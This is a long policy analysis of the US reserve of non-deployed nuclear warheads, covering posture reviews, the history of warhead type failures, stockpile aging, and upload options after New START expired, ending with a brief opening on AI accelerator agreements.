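Supporters of a larger force also cite reasons other than parity. They argue that the United States may have to deter Russia and China in simultaneous or consecutive wars, and that the two countries present a growing number of targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), opponents reply that Russia and China would build up their own forces in response. Miles's test cannot settle this disagreement because it leaves out the number of targets the force must cover.

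The Trump administration had thus told planners to account deliberately for geopolitical challenges by preserving attributes that the most obvious challenges barely affect. Its policy made the geopolitical rationale more prominent but gave no way to turn it into a number.

### What the 2022 review removed

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 kept three roles for nuclear weapons: deterring strategic attacks, assuring allies and partners, and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. It dropped hedging against an uncertain future as a formal role.

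The administration kept the reserve. Eleven months later, the stockpile was still more than twice the size of the deployed force. The administration also put off deciding whether to deploy more strategic warheads in response to the growth of Russian and Chinese forces, and until it decided, it had reason to keep warheads available for upload.

One argument for removing hedging as a role of nuclear weapons is that it differs in kind from the other three roles. Deterring an enemy and reassuring an ally are effects that nuclear weapons are supposed to have on other governments. Storing spare warheads is a way of managing an arsenal so that it can keep having those effects, rather than a purpose of having one.

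Like the 2001 rationale, a role defined by uncertainty could justify almost any number of warheads or any new weapon. If officials have to justify stored warheads by a particular danger, such as the failure of the W76, others can check whether the number stored fits that danger.

The case for keeping hedging as a role appears in the 2018 review, where the Department of Defense argued that rivals are less likely to start an arms race if they can see that the United States would match them. On this view, the reserve influences other governments before anyone loads a warhead, much as a deployed weapon does, so hedging belongs among the roles. Removing it from the list in 2022, when Russia was at war in Ukraine and China was enlarging its arsenal, could also have made it harder to get funding for spare warheads and production capacity.

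The deterrent argument has some merit, but it depends on rivals knowing that the warheads exist and that crews can load them. Russian planners don't need a list of roles to count the empty places on American missiles, so the change of wording probably did little to weaken deterrence. It also did little to constrain the size of the reserve, because the administration published no calculation linking the stored warheads to particular dangers.

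The Biden administration's decisions about individual weapons mattered more for the attributes. It canceled the nuclear sea-launched cruise missile and planned to retire the B83 bomb, but kept the low-yield Trident. By Miles's test, canceling the missile again gave an enemy a second way to defeat visible low-yield weapons, and retiring the B83 would leave the B61 and the W80 as the only warheads that could provide them. However, the Navy now plans to have the cruise missile by 2032, according to the Arms Control Association.

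### The review under way in 2026

The second Trump administration announced a new review of nuclear forces in March 2026 but had not published it by the end of November. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command, said at a conference near Omaha on August 5 that the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use. That probably means more types of short-range, low-yield weapons. Neither said directly whether the deployed strategic force would grow.

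Colby described a narrower exercise than the 2022 review, according to Newsbomb's Greek summary of *Washington Times* reporting. He said it would update the president's and defense secretary's guidance on using nuclear weapons. The details are secret, so the public may never see a full document with a passage on the reserve.

Colby's reasoning resembles the 2018 case for a range of yields. He argued that a president might refuse to use strategic weapons because the catastrophe would be out of proportion to the war's stakes, so the United States needs smaller options that an enemy would believe it might use. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley pressed the administration on these plans in a letter of November 24. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2026) presents the opposing argument that weapons that leaders regard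 as more usable make a catastrophic nuclear war more likely.

The senators also requested a classified briefing on the review and answers to their questions by December 15, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. The 2022 document remains the latest full public review. Under it, the United States has a reserve, but hedging is not a formal role of its nuclear weapons.

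## What has gone wrong with warhead types

The 2013 rules require enough stored warheads to replace any one type that fails, but they include no estimate of how likely a failure is. Most of the public evidence on that likelihood comes from a 1987 dispute. Six members of Congress, including Edward Markey, wanted to know whether the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without nuclear tests. They asked the Livermore laboratory to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study the question. Livermore's director agreed, but also had one of his senior managers write a separate report.

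Miller, Brown and Alonso argued for continued testing in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (October 1987), and supported their case by describing defects that the government had until then kept largely secret. Kidder reviewed much of the same history in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (October 1987) and concluded that it had little relevance to the warheads then in service.

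### The Polaris warhead that would not arm

The W47 was the warhead on early versions of Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. A warhead is "one-point safe" if accidentally setting off its explosive at a single point cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Livermore's designers had not made the W47 one-point safe when the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, and the moratorium, which lasted until 1961, prevented the tests they needed. They therefore added a mechanical device to keep the warhead safe until it was time to arm it, and this device led to the W47's worst defect.

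The device corroded. Inspectors examined a sample of warheads and found many in which the mechanism would not finish arming, and the number of duds was growing with age. Miller and colleagues describe the share only as "a large fraction," while later histories put it as high as three-quarters. A rebuilt mechanism would have corroded again, so the engineers replaced the whole primary, the warhead's first stage, with one that needed no such device. They exploded one to test the design, then refitted every W47 in the stockpile. The report to Congress gives no date for the repair.

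The W47 had two other faults. Maintenance crews noticed corrosion in its nuclear material. The laboratory exploded a corroded unit to learn how much corrosion was tolerable, then withdrew the warheads that exceeded the limit. Another test showed that a nuclear-armed missile defense could damage a material in the primary, which led to a further redesign.

As far as the public accounts show, stored warheads of another type played no part in any of these repairs. The early Polaris missiles carried only the W47, so the Navy had no other warhead to put on them. Until the repairs were complete, it had to rely on the W47s that still worked and on a later version of the missile with a different warhead.

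### The Poseidon warhead's explosive

The Poseidon missile, the Polaris's successor, carried the W68 warhead. During routine inspections, technicians found that the W68's high explosive was decomposing and that the decomposition products were damaging the detonators. Every W68 contained the same explosive, so the whole type was at risk.

Accounts differ on how bad the damage was. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May End Moratorium* (1986) reported that half of the 5,000 warheads would not have worked. Miller and colleagues wrote only that the warheads would eventually become inoperable. Their version is more credible, because they had access to the laboratory's records and, as opponents of a test ban, had no reason to understate the problem.

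Livermore chose to rebuild the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had tried during development. Keeping the same explosive would have meant rebuilding them every five years, at great expense and with much disruption to the Navy. According to published histories, about 3,200 warheads were rebuilt between late 1978 and 1983, and the rest were retired. That is around 640 a year, nearly twice as many as the plants could refurbish or dismantle in 2001.

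The engineers had to change other materials because suppliers had gone out of business. Stockpiling the originals would not always have helped, because the ingredients of one organic material changed significantly after two years in storage, even under refrigeration.

When Livermore exploded a rebuilt W68, the yield was unexpectedly low. Kidder nevertheless argued, in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, that the W68's problem had not required a nuclear test. Miller and colleagues told critics of the test that the result had changed their advice. The Navy had asked to relax some burdensome maintenance, and the laboratory refused, largely because of the low yield. The yield was still acceptable, so without the test the Navy would still have had a usable warhead, but it might have maintained it less carefully than it needed.

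The United States again rebuilt the failed warheads, which it could do because it then had working factories and could test the result. The Poseidon carried no other type, and replacing them all would have required thousands of spare warheads that fitted it. The W47 and W68 are therefore good evidence that a whole type can fail, but they do not show that a reserve is the best response.

### How serious the other defects were

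Miller and colleagues listed fifteen designs with problems that required nuclear tests after deployment or, for the W80, just before it. The two laboratories had put 41 designs into the stockpile since 1958. The table sorts these fifteen designs by their problems' most serious effect on performance.

| Most serious effect | Designs |
|---|---|
| Many warheads would have failed, would soon have failed, or had an unacceptably low yield | W47, W52, W68 |
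| Poor performance in extreme cold | W80, B61 |
| Performance affected by radioactive aging | B28/W49, B43, W44, W45, W50, B57, W59 |
| Production version weaker than expected | W84 |
| None; the problem concerned safety or manufacture | W79 and one design the authors could not name |

Only the three designs in the first row clearly had the kind of failure that the reserve is meant to cover. The simplest case was the W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. In 1959, two accidents with its explosive killed six people at Los Alamos, and the laboratory switched to a safer explosive. Because of the testing moratorium, designers relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments, and they were so confident in the result that they did not test it promptly when testing resumed. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos later exploded one, it produced a fraction of the expected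 yield, too little for the Army's purposes. The laboratory redesigned it and successfully tested the new version within three months.

The aging problem did less damage to each warhead but affected seven designs. An old B43 bomb and an aged W45 each exploded with half the expected yield. Scientists could easily measure how fast the radioactive material decayed, but they had misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion. After further tests to establish what the warheads needed, the remedy was mostly to change the maintenance procedures.

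Miller and colleagues used this case against an early form of the argument for a reserve, which held that other types could replace one that failed. Modern designs share explosives, detonators and security features, so one fault could affect much of the stockpile. The 2013 rules would not cover such a fault. But Miller and colleagues thought a shared failure was much less likely than in the 1960s. The seven designs also had not failed in the way the W52 had, because a bomb with half its yield is still a powerful weapon.

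The W80 is the best evidence for nuclear testing. It was ready for deployment on the air-launched cruise missile when Los Alamos exploded one at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand. The primary released too little energy to set off the second stage. Designers had already tested the warhead in the cold without a nuclear explosion and found no problem. They modified it, tested it again and changed the production specifications. Los Alamos then ran similar tests on other weapons and found a milder form of the problem in the B61.

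### How inspectors look for defects now

Routine inspections that did not involve nuclear explosions exposed the W68's decaying explosive. *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987) describes how the inspection system worked in the 1980s. Each year the military sent some warheads to the Pantex Plant, where technicians took them apart and laboratories tested the components. Some warheads went back into the stockpile. Others received dummy nuclear parts and instruments, and the military flew them on missiles or aircraft to see whether everything else worked. The laboratories only occasionally exploded a warhead taken from the stockpile.

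The United States still inspects warheads in this way, but it has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992. Instead of testing, scientists take X-ray images of imploding models of the primary, compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction, and run computer simulations that they check against data from old tests. The laboratory directors assess each type every year and report whether any problem requires a nuclear test, but so far no problem has led to a test.

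For many years the laboratories sampled about eleven warheads of each type annually. The size of the sample determines how common a defect must be for inspectors to find it. If a tenth of the warheads have a visible defect, each inspection has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Over two years and 22 inspections, the chance of finding at least one example is:

*1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90*

Sampling is well suited to finding a defect that every warhead of a type shares, because the first inspection will reveal it, as long as the fault is visible without a nuclear explosion. More inspections would not have exposed the W80's weakness at low temperatures, because technicians would have found every warhead built as designed.

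In 2019, non-nuclear tests revealed a fault shared by two weapons. Seapower's *Concerns Over Component Reliability Delay Trident Nuclear Warhead Upgrade* reports that some commercially made capacitors, planned for both the upgraded W88 submarine warhead and the new B61-12 bomb, failed to meet reliability requirements in stress tests. An expert panel advised accepting a delay and replacing the parts, and the NNSA agreed. One cheap component could have weakened both submarine and aircraft weapons. Inspectors found the fault before either weapon entered service, and fixing it required neither a nuclear test nor stored warheads.

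The W88 has since had a repair much like the W68's. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, officials expanded the W88 upgrade in 2015 to replace the high explosive as well, but gave the program no extra time. The NNSA has now finished the last of the upgraded warheads, about ten years after that decision. This was a planned program, and officials did not say the old explosive had failed, so an emergency repair might go faster. The upgrade shows that the plants can still replace an explosive across a whole type, although nobody has exploded a rebuilt W88 to see whether its yield changed, as the W68's did.

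### How long pits last

The most serious defect would be in the plutonium pit, which the United States can barely replace. When a plutonium atom decays, it throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking other atoms out of place. Over decades, helium and other decay products also build up in the metal. If this damage and buildup changed how the pit behaved under compression, the primary might produce too little energy to set off the second stage, as happened with the W80.

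To study plutonium at ages it has not yet reached, the laboratories mix in plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, compared with about 24,000 years for the plutonium in a pit. The mixture therefore accumulates decay damage many times faster than a real pit. Scientists measure its density, strength and other properties, then use simulations to estimate the effect on each warhead.

The NNSA had earlier put the minimum life of a pit at 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' work and concluded that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years as far as plutonium aging was concerned. For the others, it found the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the problem. In 2012 Livermore reported that samples aged to the equivalent of 150 years had shown no unexpected changes.

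JASON was more cautious in 2019. It criticized the government for giving too little priority to aging studies over the previous decade, though it did not replace the 2006 estimate with a shorter one. It called for a focused program of experiments and simulations, and urged the government to restore pit production as quickly as possible in the meantime. The two reviews are compatible because the evidence can suggest a long pit life even if it is unclear how well the simulations capture the effects of aging.

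The weapons in the stockpile date from the 1970s and 1980s, according to a 2020 Department of Defense handbook. In 2008, the Defense and Energy Departments gave two estimates of how long the weapons' pits last, the lower of which was at least 85 years. By that estimate, the oldest pits will be sound until at least 2055. The case for urgently producing new pits therefore depends on the chance that these estimates are too high.

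Pit aging is also a weak reason for a reserve, because stored pits age just as fast as deployed ones. A type with a small margin for error might fail well before the others, and stored warheads of a sturdier type could then replace it. But if several types reached their limits at about the same time, much of the reserve would fail with them, and only new pits would protect against that.

### How much the old failures predict

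Miller and colleagues thought that a stockpile without nuclear tests would become steadily harder to trust. In three-quarters of their fifteen cases, a nuclear test had identified the problem. Even when engineers repaired a warhead without a test, they relied on judgment gained from earlier tests. Miller and colleagues expected this judgment to begin to fade in as little as three to five years.

The loss of production makes some repairs harder too. If a warhead type developed a fault like the W68's today, Pantex could probably replace the explosive. A fault like the W47's, which required a new primary, would be much worse because the repair might need new pits. Stored warheads of another type are most valuable in this case.

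Kidder thought the old defects came more from how the laboratories had introduced warheads than from aging. Of the fourteen troubled designs he examined, he placed nine in the 1960s and five in the 1980s. In his earlier paper, he argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had entered service without enough testing. Figures from Miller and colleagues partly support him. Of the ten designs deployed between the end of the moratorium and 1964, half developed problems that needed further tests. Later designs did better, but three of the eleven that joined the stockpile after 1970 still had such problems.

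In 1985 the physicist Hans Bethe and six other former weapons scientists went further, telling Congress that they knew of no reliability problem that had required a nuclear test to discover or repair. That claim is hard to reconcile with the W52, whose low yield was discovered only when Los Alamos exploded one. Bethe's group could reply that an adequate test before deployment would have caught the problem. This is a fair defense of today's warheads, which went through a long testing program before 1992. *No Serious Problems*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organization critical of the weapons laboratories, reported that most and perhaps all of the types then in service had undergone nuclear tests as production weapons, under conditions that simulated the end of their lives.

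For these reasons, a current type is unlikely to have a defect dating from its introduction. There is less evidence about defects that develop with age, because the United States rarely kept warheads long enough for them to appear. By 1958 it had retired eleven designs at an average age of less than four and a half years. The current types were originally designed to last 20 years, and all have passed that age. Refurbishment replaces many of the aging parts. The W76, for example, entered the stockpile in 1978, and the first refurbished one returned in 2008. But each replacement part can introduce a new defect, as the capacitors nearly did.

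A rough calculation suggests that the period since 1992 is too short to show much about whether the failure rate has changed. The stockpile contained 24 to 28 designs at the dates Miller and colleagues give between 1961 and 1987. Adding together each design's years in service over that period gives roughly 680 years. Three designs had type failures in that time, about one for every 225 years of service. With the seven types the United States has now, the same rate would produce about one failure every 32 years, or about one between 1992 and 2026. The chance of no failures in that period would still be about one in three.

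No warhead type is publicly known to have failed since 1992. That record is consistent with Kidder's view that the danger has fallen, but it would also be unsurprising if the danger were unchanged. The old failure rate may well be too high for today's warheads, since it includes designs rushed into service around the moratorium, and three failures are too few for a precise estimate. But even a much lower rate would give some reason to insure against losing several hundred warheads that the country might need a decade to replace.

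The laboratories' success in certifying the stockpile is also ambiguous, because the most direct check on their judgment would be a nuclear explosion. They have certified it for more than thirty years, far beyond the three to five years after which Miller and colleagues feared a loss of expertise. But the designers of the W52 were confident too in 1962. Their successors have far better computers and decades of test data, and they avoid changes as large as the one made to the W52, so an outsider can reasonably trust them more but can't say how much more.

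The government keeps secret the information that would narrow the disagreement, including the reliability of each type, the margin by which its primary is expected to work, and the full list of defects inspectors have found. In 1987, Miller and colleagues had to leave one of their fifteen designs unnamed. Officials with access to these figures might know that the W76 has ample margins and needs little backup, or that a particular fault makes spare W88s essential. Public evidence supports keeping some reserve against a type failure, but it cannot show whether the present reserve is the right size or contains the right warheads. The United States is not publicly known to have used the reserve to replace a failed type since 1994.

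## What the reserve did when relations with Russia worsened

Russia turned hostile, as Perry had feared, while the United States was holding the reserve in case a warhead type failed. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It suspended New START a year later, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, the United States kept its reserve in storage through the annexation, the invasion and the suspension. Since the treaty lapsed, officials have said that they could load the reserve warheads, but not that they have.

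### From Crimea to the suspension of New START

On April 8, 2014, three weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, the Pentagon announced that it would deploy 50 fewer land-based missiles. According to Air Force Magazine, the Air Force kept the 50 silos "warm," maintaining them instead of sealing them so that missiles could later go back in. *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* (Payne and Schneider, 2025) uses the announcement as one source for its count of American launchers. Payne and Schneider are former Pentagon officials who want the United States to load its reserve warheads.

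The Pentagon presented the cut as part of carrying out New START, which gave both countries until February 2018 to reach its limits. Officials do not appear to have explained publicly why Russia's seizure of Crimea did not change their plans. One possible reason is that they had earlier found that Russia could gain little from expanding its strategic forces, and Russia had taken Crimea without adding any strategic warheads.

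The treaty also left the United States some room to deploy more warheads in 2022. A year into the war in Ukraine, the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads, so it could have loaded another 131 onto missiles without exceeding the limit of 1,550. It could have added hundreds more at bomber bases, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Payne and Schneider estimate that the treaty allowed about 2,200 warheads in practice. The limits alone therefore do not explain why the reserve stayed in storage. The Biden administration put off deciding on a larger force, and does not appear to have given a reason specific to Ukraine.

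When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it stopped sending data and refused inspections, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension a violation and is not known to have loaded any warheads in response. It may have had little Russian buildup to match. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said American intelligence had confirmed that Russia stayed within the limits. She was testifying two days before the treaty lapsed, at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026).

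The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024." CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026) reports that the State Department last estimated that Russia had not exceeded the caps significantly. Payne and Schneider point out that the last inspection took place in March 2020, which gave Russia years to add warheads unseen. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but the warheads under a missile's nose cone are much harder to count from a distance. Russia may therefore have added a small number of warheads, but a large increase in launchers would have been visible.

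### How crews would load the reserve

The table gives Payne and Schneider's estimates of what the United States could load without treaty limits. The starting figure for bombers is the independent estimate of weapons at American bases in early 2026.

| Weapon | Warheads before upload | Warheads after upload | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine missiles | about 960 | about 1,626 | months |
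| Minuteman III missiles | about 400 | about 1,000 | three to four years |
| Bombers | about 300 | about 716–784 | once a matter of weeks, now limited by a shortage of cruise missiles |

To add warheads to a Minuteman III, crews first bring active warheads from storage or install fresh tritium bottles in inactive ones. If the missile's payload bus holds only one warhead, they need a bus that holds several. They then drive to the silo, replace the missile's front end and return the missile to alert. The Air Force designed the missile to carry three W78s. It is unclear whether it can carry three of the newer W87s, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

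The 2001 review estimated up to a year for each squadron of 50 missiles, so 400 missiles would take up to eight years if crews worked on one squadron at a time. To finish in Payne and Schneider's three to four years, crews would have to work on at least two squadrons at once or go faster than the department expected. The supply of warheads is also a limit, since about 800 are available for the Minuteman force, 200 fewer than Payne and Schneider's total.

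**Trident.** The submarine has to return to port, but its missiles already carry several warheads each, so crews can usually add more without changing the bus. Twelve submarines with 20 missiles each would carry 960 warheads at four per missile, and 1,626 at just under seven. By some accounts a Trident can carry up to 14. Payne and Schneider assume fewer because extra weight shortens the missile's range. The submarine would then have to patrol closer to its targets, in a smaller area of ocean, where an enemy could find it more easily.

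The Navy could also carry more missiles. To comply with New START, it closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine and removed some internal parts. TWZ reported that it was unclear how much work reopening the tubes would take. The fleet has 14 submarines, according to Wolfe's testimony for the Navy, so 56 tubes are closed. At four warheads per missile, reopening them all would add room for 224 warheads, but the Navy would need 56 more missiles.

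This extra room is temporary. The Navy plans to replace the 14 submarines with at least 12 of the new Columbia class, each with 16 tubes. Twelve would have 192 tubes, compared with 280 open tubes today. Unless the Navy buys more submarines, it will have fewer places to deploy stored warheads.

**B-52.** The Air Force has 76 B-52s and converted 30 of them to carry only conventional weapons. Technicians removed the switch that enables the nuclear weapons and its connection box, fitted a plate to prevent the switch from being reinstalled, and capped the wiring. Russia complained in 2018 that the United States could easily reverse these steps, much as it had planned to do with the B-1. One retired B-52 pilot agreed that the work would not be difficult, but Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, expected it to cost "a great deal of money." In December 2024, Congress authorized the Air Force to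 make the bombers nuclear-capable again but did not require it.

Restoring all 30 bombers would add little nuclear firepower at first. The B-52's only nuclear weapon is an air-launched cruise missile. A 2007 decision cut the stock to 528, and flight tests have since used some of those. A B-52 can carry 20, so 27 aircraft could carry all 528, and the Air Force already has 46 nuclear-capable B-52s. More aircraft would be useful as replacements for bombers lost or under repair, but a substantial increase in firepower would require the new cruise missile, which Payne and Schneider expect around 2030.

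Payne and Schneider conclude that upload is "largely limited by the available number of delivery vehicles." But warheads appear nearly as scarce from their own figures, since reaching the totals in the table would take about 1,700 of the roughly 1,930 in reserve. Few would be left to replace a type that failed, and some of those would not fit the missiles that needed them.

Money is a smaller obstacle. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that loading enough warheads to reach the START II limit of 3,500 would cost the Defense Department about $100 million in one-time spending over several years. Trained people may be harder to find. Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in April 2026 that keeping bombers and missiles ready was "a monumental challenge" while the service replaced its weapons. An order to load more warheads onto Minuteman missiles would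 add to the work at the missile bases.

### What the United States has done since the treaty lapsed

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. Trump said the idea sounded good but did not accept it. On February 5, 2026, the day New START lapsed, he called for a better treaty instead. Russia had already declared that both countries were free to choose their next steps.

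The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the clearest official statement on the reserve. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the president could order the use of "non-deployed nuclear capacity" to respond to the security environment (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He cited China's buildup, Russian violations and the Russian weapons that New START had not covered. He did not announce a decision to use that capacity.

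The Air Force has been just as careful in what it says. In June 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, said his forces had the "capability and capacity" to add warheads to missiles and bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After the treaty lapsed, the command told TWZ it could load several warheads on each Minuteman and convert every B-52 to carry nuclear weapons if the president ordered it, but would not comment on what it was doing.

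On February 10, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) went further, reporting that the Navy had begun putting more intercontinental ballistic missiles on some submarines. That term means land-based missiles, so the report probably refers to Tridents in reopened tubes. Officials do not appear to have confirmed it. Even if it is accurate, the Navy may not have added warheads, since it could spread the same number over 24 missiles instead of 20.

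On March 3 the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman with two test re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. The launch is weak evidence that the United States was loading reserve warheads onto missiles, because the Air Force ran similar tests while New START was in force.

Supporters of upload were still asking for it in the autumn. On October 28, Balzer (2026) wrote in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that the administration "would be right to upload warheads." He would have had less reason to argue for this if a large upload had been publicly known. A small or secret upload could still have taken place, since the two governments no longer exchange warhead counts.

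### Whether the insured event has come

Payne and Schneider argue that the reserve exists for circumstances like today's. American officials planned the current force about 15 years ago, when they expected tolerable relations with Russia and China. Since then Russia has gone to war in Europe, and China has built hundreds of missile silos and thousands of underground facilities. The planned new submarines, missiles and bombers will arrive slowly and mostly replace old ones, so only stored warheads could enlarge the force within a few years.

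Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, argues that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time. If it relied on spare capacity to deal with China while its main forces deterred Russia, simultaneous crises with both would use up that capacity immediately. Lyons treats the speed at which the country can produce, certify and upload warheads as more important than the number it owns, and he does not call for numerical superiority.

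China strengthens this case more than Russia does. Gebara (2026) reported in Air Force testimony that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos. Bowen (2026) counts 350 new silos in all in *Restrain and Hedge*. American planners would assign two warheads to each silo in case one fails, so the silos could require 700 of the roughly 1,600 warheads that Bowen counts as deployed, leaving about 900 for Russia and everything else. A force of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads would cover the new silos and still leave enough to threaten Russia's nuclear forces.

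Bowen nevertheless opposes upload. The calculation assumes that the United States must be able to destroy its enemies' nuclear weapons before they are used, a goal strategists call damage limitation. More warheads would not achieve it, because China and Russia also have missiles on trucks, which are hard to find and track, and China has built decoys for them. Some of these missiles would survive, and several might reach American cities. Bowen thinks the threat of retaliation already deters an attack, and that retaliation does not require hitting every silo.

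An upload by Russia would also barely change the number of targets. If Russia put three warheads on a missile that had carried one, American planners would still have one missile to destroy. The extra warheads could destroy more American weapons in a first strike, but the Pentagon had earlier found that this would have little effect on America's ability to retaliate. This undermines the original reason for the reserve, but not the argument about China, whose new silos are additional targets.

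Whether rivals would respond to an upload is harder to judge. Bowen expects both Russia and China to build more, and doubts that the United States could win an arms race against China's industry. Gottemoeller worried about Russia in particular, which has active warhead and missile production lines and could load its reserves quickly. She favored keeping the limits for another year while the United States prepared to upload. Charles Richard, a retired admiral and former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that extending the limits without inspections would hold back the United States more than Russia. He wanted to start loading warheads onto land-based missiles and reopening submarine tubes immediately.

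The record since 2014 gives some support to both sides. American deployed warheads fell by about a sixth while China's arsenal grew from around 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600, so American restraint did not prevent a Chinese buildup. Richard doubted that China could be expanding its arsenal much faster, whatever the United States did. Bowen replies that rivals were reacting to American missile defenses and the pursuit of damage limitation, not just to the number of warheads. That is a reasonable explanation for Russia's new weapons meant to evade defenses, but a less certain one for China's silos. Russia kept roughly to the limits while the United States did, as Bowen would expect.

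Bowen would still keep a hedge. He prefers to invest in factories that can refurbish and build warheads, missiles and submarines, and to deploy more warheads only if China keeps expanding its arsenal quickly after 2030 and Russia expands its arsenal too. This revives the 2001 plan and has the same weakness, because the Savannah River plant is unlikely to make pits before 2035. For the next decade, his strategy depends on the warheads already in storage.

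### The employment guidance described in August 2026

The Trump administration's review may bring official policy closer to Bowen's position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the new guidance, which emphasizes limited strikes, would also give less weight to damage limitation. At the August conference, Colby acknowledged that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons.

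If the guidance no longer requires American forces to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal, China's 350 silos no longer create a need for 700 warheads. The association thinks this could remove the justification for a larger strategic force and help avoid an arms race. It also warns that the United States might come to rely on threats to use nuclear weapons first in regional wars.

Advocates of a larger force say the plan contradicts itself. They argue that a limited strike is a credible threat only if the United States would also have the advantage in a larger war, since otherwise the enemy could escalate. A congressional staff member told NBC that the study was inconsistent with Trump's promise to strengthen the deterrent.

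The new emphasis could also give the reserve a different use. Payne and Schneider propose converting W76 warheads into low-yield versions for the Trident missile, which would multiply the small number the Navy has. The government could therefore decide against a large upload and still take some warheads out of storage. But the guidance is still unpublished, and the reported change in priorities might not last.

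### Failed, successful or unnecessary

Officials wanted the reserve so that the United States could keep up if Russia turned hostile and also enlarged its strategic force. The reserve was never meant to prevent invasions, so the wars in Crimea and Ukraine do not show that it failed. Russia did turn hostile but, as far as outsiders can tell, did not enlarge its strategic force much. It instead built a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear torpedo, and shorter-range weapons that New START did not limit. Putting reserve warheads on Minuteman missiles would have been a poor response to any of these.

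The reserve would have failed if a president had ordered an upload and learned that it would take too long, or if Russia had expanded its forces faster than the United States could match. Neither is known to have happened. The first failure is possible because the Minuteman takes a long time to load, but only an actual attempt or a realistic exercise would reveal it.

The reserve may also have deterred Russia from adding warheads without being loaded, because Russian leaders knew the United States could add as many. Their offer to extend the limits fits this explanation. Timothy Morrison, a White House official in Trump's first term, told the same Senate hearing that Russia had an interest in keeping American forces bound. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, later blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability," according to the Russian state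 outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). So Moscow was aware of the reserve and probably wanted it to stay in storage. But Gatilov had an obvious reason to blame Washington, and Russia, short of money during a war, might have kept to the limits anyway. Records of Russian decisions would settle the question, but they are unlikely to become public soon.

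The remaining possibility is that the deployed force was enough to deal with Russia without the reserve. The Pentagon's finding about Russian expansion supports this, as does Miles's finding that geopolitical challenges barely affected the attributes of the American force. So does the room under the treaty that the United States left unused in 2023. Stronger evidence would be a study from 2014 or 2022 in which Strategic Command considered an upload and found no need for one. If Strategic Command instead recommended loading warheads and the White House refused for fear of breaking up the treaty, diplomacy would explain the unused reserve better than a lack of military need would.

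Until February 2026, New START and the reserve could both have restrained Russia, and nobody could separate their effects. Now only the reserve remains, apart from general statements. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping made one such statement in Shenzhen in November, on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by Sputnik. If Russia soon adds many warheads, the treaty was probably the main restraint. If it does not, the reserve might be deterring it, or Russia might not want a larger force.

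Changes in the size of the reserve are a better test of whether it deters Russia. The reserve shrank by almost a quarter between about 2014 and early 2026, and Russia did not respond by greatly enlarging its strategic force. This suggests that the several hundred warheads removed had contributed little to deterrence, though the treaty was still in force for nearly all of that time. Several hundred more are due for retirement by 2030, this time without a treaty. If Russia again adds few warheads, it will be harder to argue that the retired ones were deterring it from a buildup.

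## What proposed AI agreements would do with surplus accelerators

No international agreement limits how many AI accelerators a state may own or requires it to store any. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, but a deal with China was still only a proposal. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart that summer.

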